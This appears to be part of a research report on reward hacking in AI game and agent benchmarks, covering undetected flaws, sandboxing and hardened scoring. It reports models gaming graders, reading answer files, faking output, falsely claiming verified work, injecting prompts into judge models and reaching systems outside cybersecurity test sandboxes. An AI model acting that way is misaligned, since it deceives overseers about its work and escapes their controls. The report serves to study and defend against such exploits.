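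The o3 results show that a low hack rate does not rule out that a model avoids shortcuts only to please a grader. They come from unfinished models, so they do not show that GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 does this. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely wrote that they knew they were being tested, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

Forkast reports that in about 70% of the cases where GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo's tests, it was completely mistaken about what the test measured.

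Why a model avoids a shortcut matters for predicting what it will do in a new game. A model that aims to play as intended should leave an answer file alone even if nobody is watching, but one that avoids the file because it expects to be checked may open it in a game that shows no sign of checks.

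## Why designers cannot find every flaw in advance

A model's willingness to take shortcuts would not matter if a game contained none, so designers try to find and close them before release. The argument that they can never be sure of finding them all has five premises:

1. Designers must close every route to an unintended solution, while an agent needs only one.
2. A rich game and a capable agent need many actions and tools, and each of these adds routes.
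3. Designers test with people and with weaker models, who mostly play as intended.
4. Some flaws show only when something searches hard for a high score.
5. Repairs add code, which can have flaws of its own.

The argument is weakest for small games with a narrow interface and strongest for agents that can run programs.

### One missed flaw is enough

Suppose that a benchmark has 40 flaws and that testing finds each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance of finding them all is

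$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$$

or about 13%, and on average two flaws remain. For a 90% chance of finding all 40, the designers would need a test that catches each flaw 99.7% of the time.

Repeating the test helps a great deal if every round is independent. With two rounds, each flaw has a 0.25% chance of being missed twice, and the chance of finding all 40 rises to about 90%. A third round raises it above 99%.

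Correlation between flaws can raise or lower the chance of finding them all. If a reviewer always finds either all 40 flaws or none, a 95% detection rate means a 95% chance of finding them all and a 5% chance of missing them all. A method that always finds the same 38 flaws and never the other two also has a 95% detection rate, but it has no chance of finding all 40, and repeating it doesn't help. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of an Android app with a fault that appears only when the battery is low. A testing program that cannot simulate a low battery will miss the fault however long it runs.

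A method can find other flaws, but only after a long time. According to *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), the rate at which people discover security flaws in new software falls so slowly that some flaws emerge only after many years. *Raise or Check?* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that bugs deep in a program may take exponentially more test runs to find than bugs near the surface.

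Testers can estimate how much they are still missing. *STADS* (2018) compares software testing to cataloguing species and estimates the probability that the next test will reveal something new. As a rough guide, if the last discovery came a million tests ago, the next will take about a million more. But this estimate applies only to further tests of the same kind, so a million steps of random play that reveal nothing new are weak evidence about what an agent that plans could find.

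For a small game, designers can avoid this uncertainty by having a program try everything. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes software that starts at the beginning of a level, tries each valid action, records the resulting state, and merges identical states reached by different routes. If the map is complete, designers can use it to calculate exact probabilities, such as the 1-in-355 chance that random play solves the first level of ls20. The map would also contain the shortest winning route. A two-move win on a level that should take 20 moves would be an obvious sign of a flaw.

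Designers cannot test every sequence of actions in a large game because there are too many. An ARC-AGI-3 game that uses every available action offers 4,096 cells to click, five keys and an undo, for a total of 4,102 choices per turn. Three turns allow about 69 billion sequences, which would take more than two years to try at 1,000 frames per second, the minimum speed the foundation set for its game engine. Merging states greatly reduces the work, since many clicks do nothing or have the same effect, but the software still stops at a fixed limit when a level is too large. A game with only five keys has about 10 million sequences of ten actions, which would take less than three hours to try.

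Exhaustive checking therefore works well for some games. But it covers only the game itself, so it would not reveal a readable answer file elsewhere on the machine.

### Every action and tool adds routes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argued that complex agents with more available strategies are more likely to have a workable exploit, just as complex programs have more bugs. Part of the reason is that mechanics can be combined, and testing each one separately leaves every pair untested. A game with $n$ mechanics has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so five mechanics make 10 pairs and ten make 45.

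Designers can't simply remove combinations of mechanics, because the benchmark may depend on them. Every ARC-AGI-3 game must have several mechanics, and the later levels are hard because players have to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

Flaws can also arise from the way two programs interact. Dharna and colleagues describe agents trained to command small armies in StarCraft II. The agents earned steadily rising rewards, but they had learned to leave the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle for them.

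A narrow interface removes most such routes. When the ARC Prize Foundation tests a company's model on the hidden games, the model receives frames, replies with actions and has no tools. It therefore cannot reach the readable files, process names or second game client that Rodionov found. This is a good reason to trust those official scores more than scores from a coding agent on a developer's own machine.

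Removing tools does not close every route to an unintended solution. The network that found the Q\*bert bug had only a joystick. A company's model may also use tools behind its interface, which the foundation describes as a black box. Removing tools also changes what the benchmark measures. Coding tools greatly raised the scores of the models that Zeng and colleagues tested, so a test without tools is a poor guide to the agents many users run.

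### Testers mostly play as intended

Dharna and colleagues observe that researchers often assume a model will approach a task as a person would, and so leave some constraints out of the program. The first version of OpenAI's hide-and-seek game had no outer boundary. The hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran away forever, holding it behind them to block the seekers' view.

In human testing for ARC-AGI-3, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. But each game had only about ten players, and half of the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. Players also earned a $5 bonus for each game they solved, so they had good reason to play normally. If one player in 50 would stumble on a particular flaw, the chance that all ten players miss it is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%.

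Extra players reveal fewer new flaws if they all play in much the same way. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that more than 1,200 people had played over 3,900 preview games within about a month. Competition programs then showed that brute force could solve some of the games without reasoning. The winning program took 255,964 actions. ARC Prize's chart of human play ends at 600, although some people needed more.

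The models available before release were also poor testers. The best official score in March 2026 was 0.5%, and a model that finishes almost no levels cannot expose flaws in the later ones. Four months later, Rodionov's most elaborate agent, using a newer model, scored about 99% on the public games. The scores are not directly comparable because those games are easier and the agent had tools, but the agent could reach levels that the earlier models almost never did.

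Designers can have models look for bugs instead of just playing the game. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) reports that a system built on a language model found more bugs than human testers in two commercial games, including four that nobody had known about.

*GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026) measures the ability to find bugs in 30 games. A team of AI agents built the games, adding features until a testing agent reported enough bugs. Three professional testers then checked 378 candidate reports and confirmed the 124 bugs used in the benchmark.

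In the experiments, a model plays each game for up to 500 steps. After every action it compares the result with its prediction, and if something looks wrong, it tries to reproduce the problem before reporting it. Another model then matches the reports against a verified list of problems. In one mode the first model can only play the game, while in the other it also gets the design documents and source code.

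The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, found 60 of the 124 bugs (48.39%) when it had the documents and code, and 35.48% when it didn't. Raising the limit from 200 steps to 500 increased its score with the documents and code from 41% to 48%. Most of the easy bugs turned up within 300 steps, but the share of hard bugs found was still rising at 500, so longer play would probably find more.

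In one of the games, a text adventure called CASTLE, such a bug creates an unintended solution. The player explores eight rooms for three fragments of a key, but the bug lets them assemble the key from any two and skip one branch of the puzzle. In a separate case study, the testing agent missed this bug in its first session and found it in the second, although the human reviewers had rated it easy.

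GBQA may overstate the share of all bugs that a model can find. Its list began with reports from an AI tester, so it probably omits bugs that no AI tester noticed.

Newer models do better on a similar test. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) tested agents on an unpublished role-playing game at Riot Games. Each of 48 quests had a clean version and a version with a planted bug, and the agents could not see the source code. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of the 48 planted bugs (64.6%). Astra also found 11 bugs that nobody had planted. This is a good result for automated testing, but it also shows that the developers had overlooked at least those 11, and the total number they overlooked is unknown.

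Repeated rounds could make up for a modest success rate. If each flaw had a 65% chance of being found in each independent round, six rounds would find all 40 flaws in the earlier example about 93% of the time. This estimate fails if some bugs are much harder to find than others, as the GBQA results suggest. Models can greatly reduce the number of flaws, but designers cannot assume that none remain.

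### Some flaws appear only in a search for points

The reviewers for GBQA rejected any report of behaviour that matched the game's design. By that standard, the lagoon in CoastRunners would not count as a bug, since the targets reappear as they should and the boat earns the correct number of points. A tester looking for malfunctions could easily miss it. The problem becomes obvious only when an agent tries to get as many points as possible.

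A reward used in StarCraft II had a similar flaw. Researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units' health or shields, but one type of army has shields that recharge. Dharna and colleagues report that the agents stopped killing these units and instead let the shields recharge so that they could damage them again.

Tests with weaker agents may not reveal flaws that stronger agents will exploit. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) varied agents' abilities by changing the size of their networks, the length of training, the precision of their actions and the quality of their observations. As the agents became more capable, their performance on the real goal sometimes dropped suddenly. A designer who had tested only agents just below the point of the drop would have seen nothing wrong. Language models also hack more on harder games and after reasoning training, so testing an older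 model on an easy game is a poor way to predict how a newer model will behave on a harder one.

A flaw does no harm if no agent ever uses it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) notes that, for reward functions, hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In practice, designers need to find the flaws that agents would find, and they can look for them before release by trying to get a high score themselves.

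Wang and colleagues built a system called BenchJack to do this. They first reviewed past incidents and identified eight recurring patterns. The game examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Flaw pattern | What goes wrong | Example in a game benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scoring code share an environment | The agent can change files the scoring code uses |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | A recorded win is in a readable folder |
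| Remote code execution | The scoring code runs text from the agent as a program | The program that reads moves also executes them as code |
| Prompt injection | The agent's text can instruct a model that acts as judge | A judge reads the agent's own account of its play |
| Weak string matching | A loose text comparison accepts wrong answers | A long reply counts because it contains the secret word |
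| Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring code checks something easier than the task | A crash counts as a finished level |
| Trusting untrusted output | The scoring code accepts a result the agent could have altered | The score comes from a log the agent can edit |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require | The agent has internet access in a self-contained game |

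Wang and colleagues turned these patterns into the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no items for designers. Its seven groups cover isolation, input handling, model judges, scoring, evaluation logic, sandbox permissions and adversarial testing. For example, they advise designers to run the scoring code outside the agent's container and to test every task with an agent that gives only empty answers. If that agent scores above zero, the evaluation logic has a gap. They also advise designers to consider what would happen if the agent controlled each input the scoring code reads.

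*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an earlier checklist based on two broader requirements: an agent should succeed at the task only if it has the ability being tested, and it should get a passing score only if it has succeeded.

BenchJack automates the review with a coding agent. It maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, looks for the eight patterns, and then builds an exploit to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The exploit must go through the official evaluation and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

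Wang and colleagues audited ten benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 500 | Trusting untrusted output |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 731 | Isolation failure; trusting untrusted output |
| FrontierSWE | Software engineering | 17 | Isolation failure; trusting untrusted output |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering | 75 | Answers shipped with the test; evaluation logic gaps |
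| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 88 | Isolation failure |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 89 | Isolation failure |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 369 | Trusting untrusted output |
| WebArena | Web navigation | 812 | Answers shipped with the test; weak string matching |
| NetArena | Network management | 5,030 | Remote code execution |
| AgentBench | Several kinds of agent task | 903 | Remote code execution |

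The exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. On AgentBench, whose tasks are more varied, they succeeded on fewer than 90% of tasks. BenchJack reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either a single task or the entire benchmark. A designer who has repaired dozens of individual tasks may therefore have gained little if one flaw affecting the entire benchmark remains.

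These results show that the routes exist, but they don't measure how often models take them. BenchJack could study each benchmark's code before building its exploit, which an agent taking the test normally can't do. The 219 flaws also vary in severity, and some are useless on their own. None of the ten benchmarks is primarily a game benchmark, but Rodionov's ARC-AGI-3 set-up also exposed information and allowed unnecessary internet access.

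Automated audits are becoming common. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) covers 168 benchmarks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) found that current models could hack 16% of 1,968 command-line tasks. The system in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) passes its findings to human experts, who decide which are real faults.

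Such audits are the best reply to the fourth premise, because they search for a high score much as a determined agent would. But an audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that there are no flaws, since a later model may search better. Careful design offers no guarantee either. *TestJack* (2026) re-examined 4,487 runs that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks, three of which were built to avoid weak tests. It found that 34.4% of the runs violated a requirement of the task. Some of these violations may have been unintentional, but the scoring code still accepted work it should have rejected.

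### Repairs can have flaws of their own

OpenAI's researchers stopped the hiders from running away by putting walls around the play area and penalising agents that went too far outside it. The hiders later found a way to exploit the added walls. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall, where the seekers could no longer use it.

After a coding agent patched the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues had audited, the original exploits almost entirely stopped working. But BenchJack found new exploits in the patched versions, and the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Many of the new exploits probably used weaknesses that existed before the patches, so the result does not show how often the patches introduced flaws.

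Repairs don't have to go on forever. Suppose that each one introduces $r$ new flaws on average. If a benchmark starts with $N$ flaws and $r$ is less than 1, the total number that designers have to find and fix is

$$N + Nr + Nr^2 + \dots = \frac{N}{1-r}$$

If a game starts with 40 flaws and every five repairs introduce one new flaw, the designers must find and repair 50 flaws before none remain. If they have a 95% chance of finding each flaw, their chance of finding all 50 is about 8%.

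Some repairs, such as deleting an answer file or withholding an unnecessary tool, add no code and remove one exploit without creating another. Repeated rounds of attack and repair also brought the share of hackable tasks below 10% on the four benchmarks that had responded well to the first patch. Those benchmarks already had features such as strong isolation and predictable scoring. Patches were easy to bypass where the agent and the scoring code ran in the same process, and Wang and colleagues conclude that those benchmarks would have to be redesigned to separate the two.

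## Sandboxing the agent

BenchJack's exploits were hardest to stop where the agent and the scoring code ran in the same process. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, processes and networks an agent can reach, so it can keep the two apart. Unlike a patch, it also protects against some flaws that nobody has found. For example, an agent cannot read an answer file in a folder it cannot reach, even if the designers have forgotten that the file exists.

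In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts restrictions by whether they apply to the tools an agent may use, the machine it runs on, or the network. Designers usually combine several restrictions because each one leaves some actions unrestricted.

### Layers of isolation

| Layer | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Ordinary access to the game's memory | Files and the list of running programs on the same machine |
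| Container | Files and processes outside the container | Anything left inside it; flaws in the shared kernel |
| Virtual machine | Direct access to the host's kernel | Anything left inside it; flaws in the software that runs it |
| Network allowlist | Connections to hosts that are not on the list | Whatever the listed hosts provide or pass on |
| Fresh workspace for each run | Notes, solutions and altered files from earlier runs | Services that several runs share; what the model remembers from training |
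| Scoring on a separate machine | Changes to the tests, scoring code and results | Flaws in the score itself; harmful content in the agent's submission |

Running the game as a separate program is the weakest layer of isolation. An agent with a command line may still see the same files as the game and the same list of running programs. Rodionov's agent could have found the game's real name in that list.

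Without a sandbox, an agent's code may run inside the evaluation harness. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for its testing software Inspect, explains that tool calls run in the main evaluation process by default, but tools that execute shell commands or arbitrary code often need a separate environment. Inspect stays outside that environment and sends the agent's commands into it. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a similar setup, in which only a trusted program outside the sandbox calls the model, so the agent never has access to the model's API keys.

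A container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so code that takes over the kernel controls everything on the machine. For a puzzle game, a more common problem is information that designers leave inside the container, such as the references to ARC that Rodionov had to remove. AISI once blocked all of an agent's outside network access except its connection to language models, and the agent still worked out which organisation was running it and the operator's full name.

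A virtual machine has its own kernel. Another option, gVisor, runs programs on an imitation kernel so that their requests don't go directly to the real one. METR's *Isolation Levels* describes the drawbacks of both. None of METR's hardened options supports graphics processors, some cannot run 32-bit programs, and a web browser's own sandbox can fail inside them. These restrictions could rule out some games. Hardening can also slow programs down. In one METR test on half a processor, a loop that launched programs one after another started about 35 a second when the system recorded each start before allowing it, compared with about 410 when it didn't wait.

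A network allowlist blocks every connection except those to named hosts. It doesn't stop an agent from sending data to a host on the list, for example by uploading a file to a package index. It also doesn't cover tools that run on the model company's own servers, such as web search. METR advises evaluators to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access. Rodionov's proxy had the same gap because it had to allow connections to OpenAI.

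Starting each run in a fresh workspace keeps runs independent. If an agent could find a winning sequence from an earlier attempt, its score would partly reflect that attempt. METR also blocks network traffic between the sandboxes of different runs. Isolation is clearly right for a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3, which measures how an agent handles a game it hasn't seen before, but a test of learning over many games would have to let the agent keep its notes.

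METR recommends keeping the scoring code and hidden tests in a container with no network connection. The trusted program outside the sandbox can still reach that container by another path, but the agent cannot.

### Reaching the game through a few calls

In the strictest designs, the agent can interact with the game only through a short list of calls. *GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has agents explore web games without being told the rules, and then write working copies. *Continual Harness* (sethkarten) compares two agent scaffolds on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. One of the scaffolds interacts with the game through just two functions.

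Two other benchmarks separate the agent from the program that judges its work. *GameSWE* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has agents repair or write mods, which are add-ons for existing games such as Minecraft. *ArchEval v0.5* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has agents design parts of computers, such as memory caches, and runs each design in a simulator. ArchEval is not a game benchmark, but its simulator and scoring need the same protection.

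| Design | What the agent can reach | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| GameReplica | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard input, resets | Source code, internal state, written rules, the wider internet |
| ARC-AGI-3 with two functions | The game's current state and a way to take actions | Source code, rules, the scoring method, environment files |
| GameSWE | The mod's code, the task description and a command line | The running game, other mods, the tests, the wider internet |
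| ArchEval | Its own workspace and a few calls for submitting designs or reading permitted files | The scoring simulator, reference answers, official scoring settings |

GameReplica uses two containers. One runs the game in a browser and accepts requests for a click, a key press, a reset or a screenshot. The other contains the agent, which can write and run code there. The network they share has no route to the internet, and the agent's only outside connection is to the service that runs the model. Qiao and colleagues write the interface as a function:

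$$\mathcal{O}: (a_1, a_2, \dots, a_t) \mapsto s_t$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_t$ are the agent's actions so far and $s_t$ is the screenshot that follows. If two games would produce the same screenshots for every action an agent has tried, the agent cannot tell them apart through the interface. This is useful for checking a run. If an agent's notes correctly describe a rule from level 5 while the agent is still on level 1, and nothing on the screen could have suggested that rule, the agent guessed, remembered the game or used a leak.

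Qiao and colleagues emphasise that this boundary does not depend on the agent obeying its prompt. This is an advantage over a written prohibition, which reduced hacking in Roth and colleagues' games but did not end it. The connection to the model is still a possible gap, so the boundary holds only if provider-side tools, such as web search, are switched off.

The scores are consistent with agents having to learn the games by playing. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 93.1% for matching the games' appearance but 67.4% for implementing their rules and 54.2% for describing those rules in writing. An agent that had copied the source code should have scored about equally well on appearance and rules. But appearance may also be easier to reproduce, so the scores don't prove that the sandbox was secure.

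The ARC-AGI-3 experiment shows that an agent behind a narrow interface can still have powerful tools. An agent scaffold called Hermes ran in a container and could only read the game's state or take actions in it. It kept its tools for running code, reading and writing its own files, and storing memories. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it finished 70 levels but scored only 8.25%, because it needed on average 15.3 times the human baseline on the levels it finished. Under RHAE, a level finished at that ratio earns about 0.4% of full credit:

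$$\left(\frac{1}{15.3}\right)^2 \approx 0.004$$

Free practice in a second copy of the game would help such an agent enormously.

What the functions return matters more than how many there are. A function that returned ARC Prize's whole reply, including the identifier, would reveal to the agent which game it was playing.

GameSWE lets the agent edit a mod but not interact with the game. The evaluation harness loads the mod into the real game and runs the tests only after the agent finishes. GameSWE also restricts network access, which is important because the tasks come from open-source mods, and some of the bugs are old ones with public fixes that an agent with internet access could look for. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 69.0% of the tasks.

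In ArchEval, a program called the connector receives each design, passes it to an isolated container for scoring, and returns the result. It also controls which of the simulator's files the agent may read and removes information that could reveal reference answers. In some settings, the agent can run experiments in its own workspace, but those results never count as official scores. Wang and colleagues report that this setup prevents agents from reading hidden answers or changing the scoring simulator, its test workloads or the baseline they have to beat.

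### What the strictest sandbox cannot stop

METR warns that isolation limits where an agent can go but doesn't control what it does there. The boat in CoastRunners would circle its lagoon in any sandbox, because the agent used only the game's own controls. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents in ArchEval can overfit the feedback they are allowed to see, or exploit a mismatch between the score and the real design goal. An agent can also copy the files it started with or submit something that doesn't match its explanation. The researchers rely on records of the runs to detect these problems.

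Limiting feedback makes overfitting harder. In one ArchEval setting, an agent can repeatedly submit designs and see how each performs on the same fixed workloads, so it may find one that suits those workloads and few others. In the other two settings, the run ends with the first valid score, so the agent can't use that score to tune its design. The official competition mode of ARC-AGI-3 goes further and hides the score during the run.

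The submission itself is another gap, because it has to cross the sandbox boundary. In GameSWE, the agent's mod runs inside the same game as the tests, so it could in principle interfere with them, although the agent has never seen them. In GameReplica, language models acting as judges read the agent's code and its list of rules. Text in either could be written to influence the verdict, which is the prompt-injection flaw in BenchJack's list.

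Games have an advantage here if the agent submits only moves. An ARC-AGI-3 action is one of at most 4,102 choices, so it carries about 12 bits of information. That leaves very little room for hidden instructions, provided the server rejects any other input.

### Configuration and the incidents of 2026

A sandbox protects a test only if it is configured correctly. At METR's standard level, giving one container internet access also gives it to every other container in the sandbox, except those explicitly cut off. A designer who meant to put only a game server online could therefore put the agent online too.

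In the summer of 2026, agents taking cybersecurity tests at several organisations reached real systems outside those tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes its cases to a misconfiguration that left internet access open at an outside tester, Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reports the same cause for a case at Irregular. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes a separate incident in the company's own tests to reward hacking, seemingly impossible tasks, missing monitoring and previously unknown flaws in a service that the sandbox allowed agents to use. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that its agents had open internet access by design. Anthropic and OpenAI have since strengthened isolation and expanded monitoring.

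Models in these tests were told to attack computer systems, often with some safeguards switched off, so the results do not show how often an agent would try to leave a puzzle game. But a game benchmark's sandbox could have similar weaknesses. OpenAI had blocked network access except for installing software packages through an internal service, and the flaws were in that service. Any service an agent is allowed to use is part of the sandbox's boundary. In a game benchmark with a narrow interface, that includes the game server, so a bug in the server could also let the agent out.

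Nor is it safe to assume that an open connection will become obvious during trial runs. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Even at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing an incident in 1,000 trial runs would be only

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 10\%$$

Trying to open a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox is a much better test than waiting for an agent to use one, because it checks the setting directly.

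In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to check that configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, without internet access and under close human supervision. ArchEval automatically checks its configuration, including the simulator, workloads, constraints and the files the agent may see. At METR's strictest level, a run does not start unless all the controls can be applied.

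Anthropic also advises testers to confirm that each task is solvable, because an agent that cannot finish a task often looks for another way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind its incident had never been solved by any of its models, and that these tasks contributed substantially to the agents' behaviour. ARC-AGI-3 is partly protected from this problem because the foundation kept only games that at least two people had finished.

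### Isolation against realism

A tighter sandbox often removes something that people doing the same work would use. Someone writing a mod normally starts the game to see whether it works. Agents in GameSWE can't, so they rely on syntax checks and imitations of the game based on their own assumptions. In 191 of 617 failed attempts, the agent ended by reporting that its checks had passed or that it had verified the work. Shen and colleagues deliberately measure whether an agent can write a working mod from the code and description alone, so their results are a poor guide to how well the same agent would do if it could try the mod.

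ArchEval provides a more direct comparison because it uses the same 20 tasks with different amounts of support. The figures below are average performance relative to a standard design, counting only valid submissions. A score above 1 is better than that design.

| Model | Repeated official scores | Simulator code, but one valid official score | No simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.74 | 1.88 | 1.21 |
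| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.68 | 1.90 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.75 | 1.32 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.45 |

When models receive repeated scores, the top three perform almost equally. Without a simulator, GPT-5.5 is far ahead and the others fall below the standard design. Each model made only one run per task in each setting, so small differences mean little, but GPT-5.5's lead without a simulator is large. The restrictions change the ability being tested from improving a design through trial and error to judging it in advance.

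As a compromise based on the middle setting, tests like GameSWE could give the agent a working copy of the game in its own container and keep the tests and the official copy elsewhere. This would ruin ARC-AGI-3, where exploration is supposed to use up actions. Whether a tool is safe to provide depends on the ability the designers want to measure.

Internet access is hardest to restrict in security testing. Irregular argues that scenarios are less realistic without it, since real attackers use the internet, and AISI allowed it for a similar reason. Blocking it does less harm to benchmarks built on unfamiliar puzzle games, because the player is supposed to learn the rules by playing.

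Removing code execution would be a bigger loss. Hermes used it for 86% of its 18,717 tool calls, often to write programs that read the grid or searched for a route. sethkarten could keep it because the code ran in a container without any of the game's files.

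## Hardening the scoring code

A sandbox can keep an agent away from the scoring code, but the code must still score whatever the agent submits, and it may accept a fake solution. Designers can reduce this risk by hardening the code, which means changing it so that known kinds of unintended solution no longer earn points.

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,632 runs in which language models passed the tests for a command-line task without doing the task. The researchers told the models to look for ways to cheat, then sorted the runs by type of exploit. Many runs belong to more than one type.

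| Type of exploit | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| A program that passes the tests but contains no real logic | 62% |
| Made-up output | 29% |
| A solution that meets the letter of the instructions but not their intent | 23% |
| Reading the tests or the answers | 15% |
| Replacing system programs | 12% |
| Altering inputs that the tests rely on | 9% |
| Manipulating timers, counters or scores | 6% |

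Even a perfect sandbox would not stop the most common of these exploits, because the weakness lies in what the tests check.

### What to check and what to protect

Scoring code is easiest to fool when it checks for traces of success, such as a line in a log, a file with the right name or the agent's own report. Checking the result itself is safer. Scale Labs explains that Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, ignores the agent's account of its work and checks whether, for example, the code compiled or the server started. The speed tests in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* count only running times measured by the scoring code.

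Tests and reference solutions should be kept out of the agent's reach. The simplest way is to upload them only after the agent has finished, as described in the documentation for *harbor env*, a tool for running command-line tasks. But if the tests have to run the agent's code, that code could look for the answers during scoring. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, treats submitted code as hostile and runs it under a restricted account that cannot read the expected outputs or write to the score file. It also stops all the agent's processes before calculating the score.

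The scoring code should also start from clean files, such as the restored tests that Zhang and colleagues used. Harbor (2026), which makes software for running agent tasks, now offers a more thorough version that scores the work in a fresh sandbox and copies over only the files the task's designer has listed. But the scoring code can then check only those files. If the task was to start a server, for example, it can't check the running server, which stays in the agent's sandbox.

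Each new check needs testing too, because a check that rejects an attack may also reject good work. *Multi-step SWE* describes how its developers attacked their own scoring code, added a check after each successful attack, and ran that check on both the attack and the reference solutions.

### From a naive win check to a hardened one

In a game, the result to check is the state of the game. Suppose a coding agent is playing a 12-block level of ARC Prize's small example game, in which the player removes coloured blocks by clicking them. The designers could use several methods to decide whether the agent has won, each harder to fool than the one before.

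| The level counts as won if | What could still produce a false win |
|---|---|
| The agent reports a win | A false report |
| The game's log contains "level complete" | A line added to the log |
| The saved game contains no blocks | An edited save file |
| The game running on a separate server contains no blocks | A bug that removes blocks, or a change to the game's program |
| A clean copy of the game ends with no blocks after replaying the recorded moves | A bug that removes blocks |
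| The replay ends with no blocks, and every move obeyed a separately written rule | A mistake in that rule |

For the replay, the server keeps its own record of every move it accepts, outside the agent's sandbox. After the run, the scoring code loads an untouched copy of the level in its starting state $s_0$ and applies the recorded moves $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in order:

$$s_i = T(s_{i-1}, a_i)$$

The agent has won if $s_n$ contains no blocks. Nothing the agent did to its own files affects the outcome. The number of actions comes from the same record, so the agent cannot improve its RHAE by deleting moves from a log. Replay works only if the same moves always have the same effect, so a game with random events would also need to save its random seed.

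A replay runs the same program as the original game, so it reproduces any bug in that program. The separately written rule is there to catch such bugs. Let $B(s)$ be the number of blocks in state $s$. In this game,

$$B(s_{i-1}) - B(s_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the click } a_i \text{ hits a block} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If each move can clear at most one block, nobody can clear 12 blocks in fewer than 12 moves. A win in five moves must have broken that rule, and the scoring code can reject it even if the designers don't know how the agent did it. Most hardening blocks known exploits, but a check like this can also block unknown ones.

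The rule could be wrong, though. If a later level introduced a block that clears its neighbours when clicked, the check would reject legitimate wins. Designers can look for such mistakes by running the check on recordings of people who finished the level.

Even the strictest version would accept a copied solution, since every move in it is legal.

### Four measures on tool-use tasks

Three studies have measured how well hardening works. All of them use coding or tool-use tasks, so their results apply to games only by analogy.

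In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Kunvar Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks in cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files. The ordinary version had the scoring script and some leftover metadata in the agent's workspace, which Thaman describes as common practice in public benchmarks. The hardened version added four measures, which Thaman also tested one at a time.

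| Condition | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| No hardening | 6.5% |
| Varying file names or adding a random code that later files must contain | 5.2% |
| Checking that the agent carried out each step | 4.4% |
| Removing metadata and limiting which files the agent can read | 4.1% |
| Scoring outside the sandbox, with protected files and strict input formats | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The four reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, but there were only 6.5 to remove, so some measures must block the same exploits. This overlap is useful because one measure can still stop an exploit when another fails.

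Hardening barely changed the share of tasks the models completed correctly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. In one run, OpenAI's o3 copied the answer from a metadata file in two steps instead of searching a large log. When the file was removed, o3 solved the task without a shortcut, so it had not needed one in this case.

Reading the metadata counts as an exploit, so removing the metadata was bound to cause some of the drop to 0.8%. The exploits are also identified by fixed rules, which may miss new kinds. Thaman therefore treats the reported rates as lower bounds and expects hardening to become less effective as models improve, unless designers keep updating it.

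Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, in which later steps need files from earlier ones. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, somewhat more common at three and four, and much more common at five, where the rate averaged 8.1%. At six and seven the rate levelled off or fell slightly. Thaman attributes the jump at five to step 5 being the first one scored on data the agent cannot see, so the agent can no longer check its own work. This is plausible, but each of the 13 models attempted only five chains of each length, so the 8.1% average represents about five of 65 chains.

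If the explanation is right, hiding the tests gives an agent more reason to fake its work, because the agent can't tell whether the work is good enough. Most games avoid this problem by showing the player immediately whether a level is won.

### The hacker-fixer loop

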